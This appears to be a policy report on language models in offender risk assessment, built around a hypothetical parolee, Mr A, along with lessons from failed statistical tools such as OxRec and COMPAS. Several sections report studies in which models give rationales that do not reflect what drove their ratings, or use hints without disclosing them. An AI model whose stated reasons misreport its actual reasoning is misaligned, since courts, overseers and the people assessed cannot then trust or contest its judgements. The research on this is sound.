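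Researchers can check a model's ratings against what people later did. Its rationale, the reasons it gives for a judgement, is harder to check because researchers have to find out which factors influenced the judgement. A rationale is faithful if it names those factors. It can be faithful even if the judgement is bad, as it would be if a model rated Mr A "high" because he is left-handed and gave that as its reason.

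### Predicting rearrest from parole hearings

The best result for language models comes from parole. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, prompted seven models to assess the risk of rearrest from 113 transcripts of parole hearings. They compared the models' predictions with those of a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases, each with 91 administrative variables. GPT-5 beat the statistical model despite having no specific training on arrest outcomes.

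Statistical tools are a demanding standard, since they have outperformed clinical judgement in research going back seventy years. The statistical tool in this study probably comes from the same two researchers' earlier work on parole in New York, where the variables included age, sentence length, time in prison and previous arrests. They estimated that the parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests, according to UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023). If GPT-5 predicts better than such a model, it presumably also predicts better than the board.

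The reason GPT-5 won is less clear. It may have weighed the evidence better or just had better evidence. Parole hearings cover things that administrative variables don't record, such as how someone talks about the offence and who will be waiting at home. In a Stanford doctoral thesis on California hearings, Hong describes transcripts of several hundred pages and almost no structured data.

Text can add information. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) predicted recidivism from messages exchanged by people in male and female units. Including the messages raised the AUC to between 0.70 and 0.72, up to 35% higher than with background facts alone. The gain looks so large partly because the background facts alone were barely better than chance, with an implied AUC of about 0.53. The predictions came from statistical models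 fitted to the text, not from a chatbot's opinion. An agency impressed by GPT-5's win might therefore do as well with a statistical tool that used the transcripts.

A sample of 113 cases is too small to measure GPT-5's lead precisely. Suppose that 34 of the 113 people were rearrested and that GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.70. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.59 to 0.81, so the tool could be barely useful or better than most in use. For comparison, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial tools. It also cites another review in which AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82 across all studies, but only from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Small samples may therefore account for much of the apparent difference between good and bad tools.

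If both methods rated the same people, the gap between them is easier to measure than either AUC, but a lead of a few points could still be luck. Testing seven models makes a lucky lead more likely, because even if all seven were exactly as good as the statistical model, the best of them would probably come out ahead in a sample this small. It is somewhat reassuring that GPT-5, one of the strongest models of its time, did best. Current models are stronger and would probably do at least as well.

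Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of danger. Police make more arrests in areas they patrol heavily, and unreported assaults are not counted. Like the 26% score, a good prediction of rearrest would not show the court whether Mr A will hurt his former partner. Only people whom the board released could be rearrested in the community, so we can probably learn little from the result about the people who worried the board most, because they stayed in prison. Laqueur and Copus faced the same problem, known as selective labels, in their New York study.

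### Where models do worse

Models have done less well when given only a few coded facts. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on short descriptions of 1,000 real defendants in Florida. Each description gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and counts of earlier offences. The models had to predict, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The researchers compared the answers with arrest records, with the scores of COMPAS (a commercial risk tool used in American courts) and with the majority votes of lay people recruited online.

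None of the models did better than the lay people or COMPAS. On average they were less than two percentage points behind COMPAS in accuracy, though nobody had trained them for the task. But all three predicted reoffending more often than it happened, whereas the lay people and COMPAS predicted it at close to the true rate of 47.6%. The models' answers matched the lay people's in 83% to 87% of cases and COMPAS's in only 60% to 67%, so they seem to have learned something like popular intuition about who reoffends. Adding the COMPAS score to the prompt made the models more accurate.

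In the same experiment, the researchers attached photographs to the descriptions, expecting them to be a distraction, and the predictions changed. Blank placeholder images changed them in much the same way. A person's rating could therefore depend on whether the file included an attachment, even one that contained no information about them.

These models are now more than two years old. Newer ones should be more consistent, but they probably wouldn't be much more accurate on this task. Lay people, a commercial tool and three language models were all about equally accurate, which suggests that the facts themselves limited accuracy.

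Brown, Yan and colleagues found a similar result in medicine. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, they report that conventional machine learning models trained on local patients predicted better than language models from electronic health records. Language models seem most likely to do well where the evidence is mostly prose and past cases are scarce, and least likely where an agency has thousands of past cases in a database. Probation services have both written notes and coded records, so it would make sense to use a statistical tool for the coded facts and test whether a language model adds anything from the notes.

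Language models are also better at ranking people by risk than at putting a number on that risk. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model on 31 datasets and found that they often misjudged how high the risk was even when they ranked cases well. Such a model might give Mr A a 60% risk and another person on the caseload 40%, when the true figures were 26% and 15%. An officer could still use the ranking to decide whom to visit first, but the figures would badly mislead a court deciding whether Mr A poses a "significant risk".

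An agency with enough data on past outcomes can correct overestimation by rescaling the numbers, but it can't rescale a phrase such as "a real possibility". *Man and machine* notes that very few validation studies report calibration, so conventional tools are not obviously better documented in this respect. How much overestimation matters depends on the harm each error does, and *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis* judges the use of models in forensic psychiatry by that standard.

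### Models against forensic experts

The studies above tested predictions. Forensic psychiatrists and criminologists more often use structured professional judgement, and the HCR-20V3 is one of the most widely used guides for it. It lists 20 risk factors for violence: ten historical (such as previous violence), five about the person's current clinical state, and five about managing future risk.

*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) compared three clinical criminologists with the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024. Each expert had at least eight years' experience. All six assessed the same ten invented cases and rated overall risk from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

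The models' ratings averaged 3.4 and the experts' averaged 2.8. The models also agreed with each other more than the experts did. Farber measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when assessors rate every case identically and close to 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.79 for the models and 0.56 for the experts.

The models and the experts emphasized different things in their written assessments. The models mentioned previous violence an average of 7.3 times, compared with 4.3 times for the experts, and the gaps were similar for substance abuse and mental disorder. In one case, an expert acknowledged the history of violence but noted that the patient's impulse control had improved markedly over six months, while Claude wrote that the recurring history indicated a high risk of more violence. The models also recommended intensive treatment more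 often than the experts did, and gradual reintegration less often.

If this pattern is real, it would count against Mr A. His two convictions will stay in his file permanently, while the evidence that he has changed consists of a new flat, a job and whatever his officer has noticed. Farber suggests that models give too much weight to history because files record it as discrete facts, whereas motivation to change is vaguer and depends on context. This is plausible, but counting mentions shows only what the assessments discussed, which may not be what moved the ratings.

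The pilot used invented patients, so there are no reoffending outcomes to show whether the models were too harsh or the experts too lenient. It also didn't really test the HCR-20V3, because the models received only general instructions and the cases, not the manual or any of its text, as a correction in December 2025 clarified. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Farber reports that 15% of the 30 expert ratings were "low", but 15% of 30 is 4.5. The confidence intervals for individual assessors are too narrow for ten cases each. The direction of the findings may well be right, but the exact numbers aren't reliable enough to base policy on.

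### Would the model give the same answer twice?

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can produce different ratings. Suppose an officer runs Mr A's file 20 times and gets "high" 14 times and "medium" 6 times. Of the 190 possible pairs of runs, 91 are both "high" and 15 are both "medium", so two randomly chosen runs agree about 56% of the time. Two officers who each ran the file once would get different ratings about 44% of the time. Neither would know that the other's rating differed, and the court would see whichever rating came up.

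Software settings can reduce the randomness. Mallari and colleagues set it to the minimum and ran every experiment three times, and Llama's results did not vary in their basic test. This makes a rating repeatable but no less arbitrary. If Mr A's case is close to the line between "medium" and "high", a fixed setting will put him on the same side every time and hide how close it was. A slight change in the prompt might put him on the other side. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal article, raises a related problem with using models to interpret legal texts, finding published results "brittle and frequently arbitrary". Running the file many times and reporting how often each rating comes up would be more honest.

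*Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot on predicting criminal sentences, found that language models' predictions were consistent between runs and between models, and correlated strongly with the sentences courts had imposed.

Ratings can agree and still be wrong. A model that rated everyone "high" would give the same rating every time. Several models can also make the same mistake because they are trained on much of the same text, so agreement among three models about Mr A is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who assessed him independently.

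Agreement with human decision-makers is a similarly limited measure of how well models judge risk. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with judges' decisions in 150 cases. Models that matched the judges perfectly would also have reproduced their mistakes, and parole decisions contain many mistakes if the New York estimate is roughly right.

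Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, used a different standard, people's own ratings of their risk. They built short case descriptions from the experiences of 180 people, 50 of whom had experienced partner violence, and asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet how severe the risk was. The models agreed substantially with the participants' ratings, though they did less well on suicide risk. The researchers chose this standard because they wanted to test whether models understood people's accounts rather than whether they could predict harm. A model that does well on it might be useful for recognising descriptions of abuse. But victims can underestimate or overestimate their danger, and the researchers did not follow up what happened to them.

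A high accuracy figure may not show that a model judges individual cases well. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in free-speech cases. With minimal instructions, it was right in 82% of 22 cases. The court had found a violation in 77% of them, so answering "violation" every time would have given only one fewer correct answer. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four models on a full term of US Supreme Court cases. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but conventional measures overstated their performance. A risk model could similarly achieve fairly high accuracy by rating people like Mr A as typical men of 34 with two convictions and ignoring everything their officers have written.

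### How to test a rationale

A reader can't tell from a rationale alone whether it is faithful, because a model can write a sensible reason that played no part in its judgement. Researchers therefore use a counterfactual test, in which they change one fact in the input and see whether the output changes.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and explains its decision by saying that staying late seems generous. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation must mention the secrecy if the decision changes, and must not cite it as a reason if the decision stays the same.

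The same test works on Mr A's file. Suppose again that 14 of 20 runs rate him "high", and that the rationale cites his earlier convictions and his Sunday visit to the house. The officer makes one change at a time and runs each version 20 times. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Change to the file | Did the rationale cite it? | "High" ratings out of 20 | Likely explanation |
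|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 | Starting point |
| Remove the earlier convictions | Yes | 5 | The convictions moved the judgement |
| Remove the Sunday visit | Yes | 14 | The visit probably made no difference |
| Move his address to a poorer district | No | 20 | The address matters and the rationale hides it |
| Reword a remark about the weather | No | 13 | Ordinary variation between runs |

The repeated runs are essential because two runs of the unchanged file would disagree 44% of the time. An officer who removed the convictions, ran the file once and saw the rating change from "high" to "medium" would have almost no evidence that removing them caused the change.

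The harmless edit to the weather remark is needed for a similar reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of a model's written reasoning was enough to change some of its decisions. Simply counting changed decisions would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on the content of its reasoning. A comparison with neutral filler text showed a smaller but still reliable effect.

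A rating that stays the same when a fact is removed is harder to interpret than one that changes. Mr A's file contains an assault as well as the Sunday visit, and the assault might be enough for a "high" rating on its own. The visit could then be a genuine reason that isn't needed to reach that rating, or it might raise his risk by a few points without putting him in another band. Asking for a percentage and removing facts in combination would help, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of facts.

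### What the tests have found

In the parole study, Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its own predictions, even though its accuracy was the most impressive in this literature. A parole board therefore could not take the model's reasons at face value.

Other studies have tested whether reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, show in that working how they reached the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that models used hints planted in the prompt without disclosing them. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models by inserting a flawed argument for the opposite conclusion at the start of a model's working. To count as faithful, the model's reasoning and answer had to be consistent with each other both with and without the insertion, and the insertion had to have some effect.

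By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. In most of these, the model gave a different answer from the one its reasoning supported, or changed course without explaining why. The problem was worst in mathematics and code and less common in legal questions, which is mildly encouraging for risk assessment. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness once the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks. The results show that a model's answer can differ from the one its visible reasoning supports, but 49.7% isn't an estimate of how many real rationales are false, because the study planted bad arguments in the models' reasoning and nobody does that to a probation model.

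The most useful recent study for this purpose, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), tested four models on decisions about launching a system in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection, not on decisions about offenders. The models could first inspect safety evidence, usually at a cost, or skip it. When they explained a decision to inspect, at least 92% of the explanations weighed likely costs and benefits. The chance of a problem should matter a great deal in such a calculation, but raising it from 10% to 70% increased the rate of inspection by at most 21 percentage points.

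Tafveez then edited single facts in cases where a model had skipped the evidence. Removing the cost of looking reversed the decision in at least 91% of cases for every model. The models cited the chance of a problem in their explanations, yet raising it to 70% reversed only 9% of decisions for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. In borderline cases, the way the prompt described the evidence could strongly change the decision, and the explanations mostly didn't mention it.

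The edits covered selected cases where a change was possible, so these percentages show what can sway a decision, not how often it does. They are still troubling for risk assessment, where readers mainly want to know the likelihood. An assessment of Mr A could discuss the likelihood of another assault at length while the recommendation depended mostly on how serious it would be.

A model's explanation can also correctly describe a problem that its code ignores. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare and other fields. Past decisions distort child-welfare records, since a child whom social workers helped may appear never to have been in much danger. When the prompt gave no hint of this problem, five of the newest models mentioned it in their explanations but failed to deal with it in their code in 86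 of 150 child-welfare responses (57%). Some responses openly stated the limitation, so this wasn't always concealment. But a manager who read only the explanation could easily assume that the model had solved the problem.

Researchers cannot test most of the reasoning of some commercial models because it is hidden. In the human rights study, GPT-5.4 used an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or parts of words) on internal reasoning, depending on the instructions, and the researchers paid for them. The visible assessments averaged roughly 960 to 1,340 tokens. The service can return a summary of the hidden reasoning, but the summary was empty half the time under the minimal instructions. Raina and colleagues decided that there was nothing reliable to score in the hidden part, so they evaluated only the visible text.

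That text improved with better instructions. When the prompt set out the legal steps an expert would follow, law students rated the model's coverage of them at 4.45 out of 5, up from 3.95. But its predictions did not improve, and it got one fewer case right. AI graders were consistent with each other but agreed only weakly with the students. An agency's template could similarly produce a thorough discussion of triggers and protective factors in every assessment without improving the ratings.

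### People's reasons are often reconstructed too

Defenders of these tools can reply that human professionals are no better. Psychologists have often found that people explain their choices with plausible reasons that had little to do with how they chose. Photographs influence both people and models, but a probation officer is unlikely to list a photograph among the reasons for a decision. Mallari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which lay people predicted less reoffending when they saw a photograph with the defendant's description. Their own analysis found that telling lay people the defendant's race changed their decisions about Hispanic defendants by about 6%.

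Institutions don't disclose all their thinking either. Hong describes parole boards' decision processes as poorly documented and largely hidden from the public. Raina and colleagues compare a model's hidden reasoning to a student's notes in an exam or the human rights court's private deliberations.

This reply works against anyone who rejects models for giving unfaithful reasons but accepts an officer's reasons without question. Models are also easier to test than officers, because an agency can run a model on Mr A's file with and without the Sunday visit, but it can't make an officer forget the visit and assess him again.

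The test is much less help to Mr A if he wants to contest the assessment. To run it himself, he would need the same version of the model, the exact prompt and every document that went into the prompt. He will rarely have any of these, and the agency may not have kept them.

Mr A or his lawyer can, at least in principle, question an officer about a rating. They can ask when the officer learned of the visit, why the job counted for so little and what would have lowered the rating. The answers may be self-serving, but they come from the person who made the judgement, and the lawyer can compare them with the officer's notes. A model asked the next day why it rated Mr A "high" will write a new explanation from the file and its earlier text. It has no memory of what produced the rating, so the new explanation may be no more faithful than the first.

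Disproving a stated reason may also achieve less when a model wrote the assessment than when an officer did. Suppose the assessment rates Mr A "high" and cites the loss of his job, and he produces a recent payslip. An officer who had relied on the job loss would have to lower the rating or explain why it still stands. A model whose stated reason had not determined the rating could process the corrected file, give the same rating and cite his convictions instead, so Mr A could keep disproving reasons without ever addressing the one that mattered.

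The person being assessed is probably in the worst position when an officer signs a rating that a model drafted. Under questioning, the officer will sincerely explain why "high" seemed right, but those are the officer's reasons for accepting the rating, and the model may have produced it for different ones. If the officer had written down a rating before opening the draft, the case would include at least one judgement that the person who made it could explain and defend.

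## What do the failures of statistical risk tools show?

A language model's stated reasons may not explain its ratings, so agencies need other ways to detect errors. They can learn from statistical risk tools, which officials have relied on for decades. Inspectors, journalists and academics have caught several of these tools failing. The software can contain mistakes, the formula can predict the wrong thing, the errors can fall more heavily on one group than another, and the tool may not suit the people it scores. AI-written assessments could fail in the same ways, but many of these failures would be harder to find.

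### Faulty software: OxRec in the Netherlands

Dutch probation officers write reports advising prosecutors and courts about suspects, convicted people and prisoners. From 2018 they had to complete OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, for every report. An officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions on matters such as age, sentence length, work, income and drug use. The software adds up a weight for each answer and converts the total into a probability of reoffending within one year and within two. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry, on a Dutch government website, classes the risk of any reoffending within two years as low up to 29%, medium from 30% to 49%, and high from 50%.

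In 2025 the country's justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, examined how the service used OxRec. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), found that the service had never applied the tool correctly. The inspectors read the source code, its version history and the design documents, and compared them with the formula published by the tool's developers. They found three defects, all dating from 2018.

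The most serious error was that the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for people in prison on everyone else and vice versa. This underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for people outside. Mr A is not in prison, so the swap would have raised his score. In the inspectors' simulations, the average overestimate was 6.2 percentage points, which would turn his 26% into 32% and move him from "low" to "medium".

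The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as though they had never been there. Because of the swap, it scored these people with the formula for prisoners, which was the right one for them. The two mistakes cancelled out, so fixing only the swap would have made this group's scores wrong.

The third defect was the weight for drug problems, which was 0.512 in the software but 0.571 in the published formula for general reoffending. OxRec comes from a Cox regression, which models how quickly people reoffend. In this kind of formula, the wrong weight makes a drug user's predicted rate of reoffending about 6% too low. The error is small, but someone who should have scored 30.5% would have scored roughly 29% and been classed as "low".

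Two questions from the original tool were missing as well. One asked about migration background, which the service left out because the Dutch constitution forbids discrimination by ethnicity. Nobody refitted the formula without this question. Everyone received 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. The other question asked about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data used to check the tool did not record this, so the software assumed that nobody had such an illness. An officer assessing a man with psychosis could not enter this, and the man's score came out too low. Shortcuts like these can be reasonable for estimating the average risk of a population, but they produce errors for individuals.

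To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in total. They scored each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did.

| Result of the Dutch software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

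About 21% of combinations were in the wrong band for general reoffending. The effect on violent reoffending was smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less there.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put the share of wrong assessments at "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". This is probably a loose rounding of 21%. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the responsible minister, Claudia van Bruggen, answered a member of parliament's question about the quarter with 21% for general and 6% for violent reoffending. The press office may instead have counted combinations with at least one wrong band, a share that must lie between 21% and 27%, but the inspectorate did not explain its figure this way. The 21% is the better number to use.

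However, neither figure is a share of real recommendations. The simulation gave every combination of answers equal weight, so among people with a drug problem, a married woman with a high income counted as much as an unmarried man with a low income, whom probation officers presumably meet far more often. Staff used OxRec a little over 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024 (the press release rounds this to 44,000). The number of people who got the wrong band each year could be higher or lower than 21% of that, or about 9,000. The usual direction of the errors is also uncertain. Risk was too low in 75% of the simulated combinations, but the swap pushed scores up for people outside prison. If they make up more of the real caseload than of the simulation, overestimates were more common than the table suggests.

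The simulation also counted the two missing questions as errors, so repairing the software would not bring the 21% down to zero, although van Bruggen attributed the whole figure to faulty implementation. "Correct" here means "as the developers designed it", which apparently includes the question about migration background that the service had good reason to drop. Rerunning the formula on the answers officers really entered would be more useful. This seems feasible, because the service has been collecting data since 2018 that the inspectorate thought good enough for retraining the tool.

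Nobody noticed the swapped formula for seven years because it still produced believable percentages, and probation officers often don't learn whether the people they assessed went on to reoffend. The service had too few software tests and did not routinely check predictions against outcomes. Working out one case by hand from the published formula would probably have exposed the swap.

Staff also had little encouragement to doubt the tool. They heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and training material encouraged them to adopt OxRec's answer over their own in some situations. The software showed them the score and then immediately asked for their final judgement, without showing which answers had contributed most to the score. In 2023 and 2024 their judgement matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. Some of those officers would have reached the same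 view anyway, and nobody can say how many. But some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said they gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, or let it settle doubtful cases.

The comparison with a coin made the tool look better than it was. OxRec's developers tested it on Dutch data before the launch and got an AUC of 0.68, which is better than a coin but well short of reliable. That figure is for the formula as the researchers ran it. Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of the version with the swap, which officers were told to trust over their own judgment.

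The inspectorate warned the service's directors in July 2025, and the service repaired the swap that autumn. It stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the date of the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Van Bruggen defended the delay, saying that so many officers needed new working arrangements first. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times between the warning and the pause. They now rely on structured professional judgement, with measures such as a check by a second person in place of the score. The ministry wants to bring OxRec back once the service has verified all the software, and it promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. No update appears to be public.

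### Would anyone find the same fault in free text?

A system that drafts assessments can have similar defects. It might load the template for prisoners when the person is on bail, cut off the end of a long file, or be prompted to treat "not recorded" as "no". OxRec had essentially this last defect in how it handled severe mental illness.

Inspectors could find some of these faults in the same way, by reading the prompt and the code around the model, but they would not have a published formula. The Dutch inspectors knew the right answer for each of 2.9 million combinations, so they could count the wrong ones. There is no right text for a file about Mr A, and no list of all possible files. Inspectors could still run counterfactual tests, such as changing whether the file says the person is in prison. This would probably reveal a swap, but would give only a rough idea of how many past assessments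 were wrong.

One advantage of prose is that its errors can be easier to spot. OxRec's users saw a percentage with no explanation, but if a narrative described a man on bail as "adjusting well to the wing", anyone who knew him would notice the mistake. This advantage disappears if the model writes its narrative to justify a faulty score. A model given "32%, medium" for Mr A can easily find two old convictions to support it, and the court then receives the wrong number along with reasons to believe it.

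### Predicting the wrong thing

A tool can work exactly as its designers intended and still be dangerous because they chose the wrong outcome to predict. A common version of this mistake is decision dependency, which arises when past decisions changed the recorded outcomes.

Consider a child protection agency that wants to know which children will come to harm if it does nothing. Suppose that 40% of high-need children come to harm without services and only 10% with them. The agency has helped most of these children, so its records might look like this:

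| Group | Children | Harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need, received services | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| High need, no services | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Lower need, no services | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Of the 1,000 high-need children, 130 (13%) came to harm. A tool fitted to all the records would estimate the risk at 13% for high-need children and 20% for lower-need children, ranking the two groups the wrong way round. Because the services worked, the records make the children who needed them look safe. If the agency followed the tool and stopped helping high-need children, about 400 would come to harm instead of 130.

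The usual accuracy checks would not reveal this. As long as the agency keeps helping the same children, 13% of the high-need group will come to harm, so the tool is well calibrated. But it predicts how often children come to harm when the agency helps them, and the agency needs to know how likely they are to come to harm without help.

In this example, the agency can fix the problem simply by fitting the tool only to children who received no services, which gives 40% and 20% and puts the groups in the right order. The agency wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected harm Y without services for a child with recorded facts X. Fitting the tool to everyone gives E[Y | X], the expected harm after whatever the agency did. Fitting it only to the children without services gives E[Y | X, T = 0], where T = 0 means "no services".

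That last quantity equals the first only under certain assumptions. One is that some children of every kind went without services, since otherwise there is nobody to learn from. Another is that the records include whatever led staff to help one child and not another. Suppose staff left those 100 high-need children without services because a reliable grandmother had moved in with each of them, and the form had no field for this. Then the 40% would be too low for high-need children without such a grandmother. An analyst can't tell from the data whether staff had unrecorded reasons like this, and has to ask them.

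Language models now write code to build such tools, so it matters whether they recognise the problem. Zhang and Coston, cited earlier, tested this with 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the child-welfare task, the model saw a description of the data and ten invented records from a hotline whose staff decide which reports about children to investigate. It then had to write code to predict which children would be reported again within six months.

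Without guidance in the prompt, none of the 169 usable responses from the six older models dealt with decision dependency in the code. The five newest models did so in 34 of 150 responses (23%). Another 86 (57%) acknowledged the problem only in prose, and 63 of those included an open warning. A warning is better than silence, but a busy agency could still skip it and run the code. Results also varied a lot between models of the same generation. Claude Opus 5.5 got it right in 24 of 30 attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30.

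Encouragingly, the newest models needed little help. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how decisions affect outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, these models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses across child welfare, healthcare and employment. The older models did so only a little more than half the time. The newest models therefore seem able to use the method but need the prompt to explain why it is relevant. Someone who understands the problem can provide that explanation, but is also the least likely to need reminding of it. Analysts may not correct the model either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

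Even suitable code came with little discussion of its assumptions. When the prompt simply told the newest models to use only the untreated cases, only 36% of their child-welfare responses named any assumption this requires, so an agency would often have to think of the grandmother itself. The researchers judged the code by reading it without running it, so some of it may fail for more ordinary reasons.

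Decision dependency can affect written assessments as well as statistical scores. Suppose Mr A has spent a year under a no-contact condition and has not assaulted his former partner during it. A model summarising his file might write that there have been "no further incidents" and that the risk has fallen, and recommend lifting the condition. But the condition may have prevented an assault, in which case the year without incidents is weak evidence of what he would do if it were lifted.

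A careful reader can find this mistake in a single written assessment by checking which measures were in place while nothing happened. The same mistake is harder to find in a formula, where it is part of a weight. Counting how often it happens across thousands of narratives would be much harder than finding it in one, because every file needs a reader who knows which measures were in place and when. With a formula, one correction to the training data changes every future score.

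### Unequal errors

The best-known dispute about risk tools concerns COMPAS. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

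Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same thing for Black and white people. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black people and 59% of white people reoffended, so by that standard the tool treated the two groups nearly equally.

Both sides had their numbers right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equation that shows why the two findings go together:

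FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as risky who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. ProPublica compared the two groups' FPRs, and Northpointe compared their PPVs.

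Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 500 people reoffend, so the base rate is 50%. The tool flags 300 of them. Since those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 in 500, or 40%.

In the second group, 300 people reoffend, a base rate of 30%. The tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 17%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

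Adjusting the formula cannot remove this conflict unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean flagging only 26% of the people in that group who reoffend, compared with 60% in the other group. Someone has to decide which inequality is worse. A man who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, as does an official about the PPV if he wants "high" to mean the same thing in every report.

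The base rates are also open to dispute. In Broward County, the reoffending rates recorded in police and court data were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If officers are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the recorded gap is larger than the gap in real offending, and a tool that matches the data reproduces that error in its scores.

The equation applies to any method of sorting people into "risky" and "not risky", including a probation officer's intuition and a language model's prose. Replacing scores with narratives therefore doesn't avoid the conflict, and it makes the inequality harder to measure. ProPublica could analyze COMPAS because it gave each person a score from 1 to 10. With narratives, researchers would first have to decide whether a phrase like "a real possibility" counts as a flag, and the result could depend on that choice. If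 each assessment ends with a risk band, researchers can use the bands, but two people in the same band may still get very different descriptions.

Even when a risk tool produces numerical scores, the agency using it may not test it fully. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because many people with a migration background live in the same districts. The probation service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the probability by only 0 to 2% on average. As the inspectorate observed, a question with such a small effect probably doesn't improve the predictions much, which is an argument for removing it. The service had never compared OxRec with and without the neighbourhood and income questions, or checked whether its errors affected some groups more than others.

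Someone could make that comparison in an afternoon by deleting two of the 13 questions and refitting the formula. But a case file can reveal a person's background through a name, a school, an interpreter's invoice or a remark about a cousin's wedding. Deleting all of these would be difficult and would sometimes remove facts that matter to the risk.

### Old data and a different population

OxRec's weights come from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service used them in 2025 on a population that included unconvicted suspects. Definitions also differed for 11 of the 13 questions. For example, in Sweden a person counted as employed with at least four hours of paid work a month, while in the Netherlands voluntary work and looking after children also counted.

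Before adopting the tool, the service had its developers test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. They found that it greatly overestimated these people's risk, and corrected this by multiplying everyone's probability by the same factor. This fixed the average but left the ranking unchanged, so the AUC remained at 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. Improving the ranking would have required refitting the weights to Dutch data, which nobody did.

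The service's tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences were older still. Researchers developed the main one, STATIC-99R, mostly on North American data from 1957 to 2007. A Dutch study of men from 1995 to 2002 found a reasonable AUC of 0.74 but did not examine calibration. The two companion tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, seem never to have been tested on a Dutch population. The inspectors found no mistakes in the code for these three tools, but correct installation does not guarantee that the predictions suit the population.

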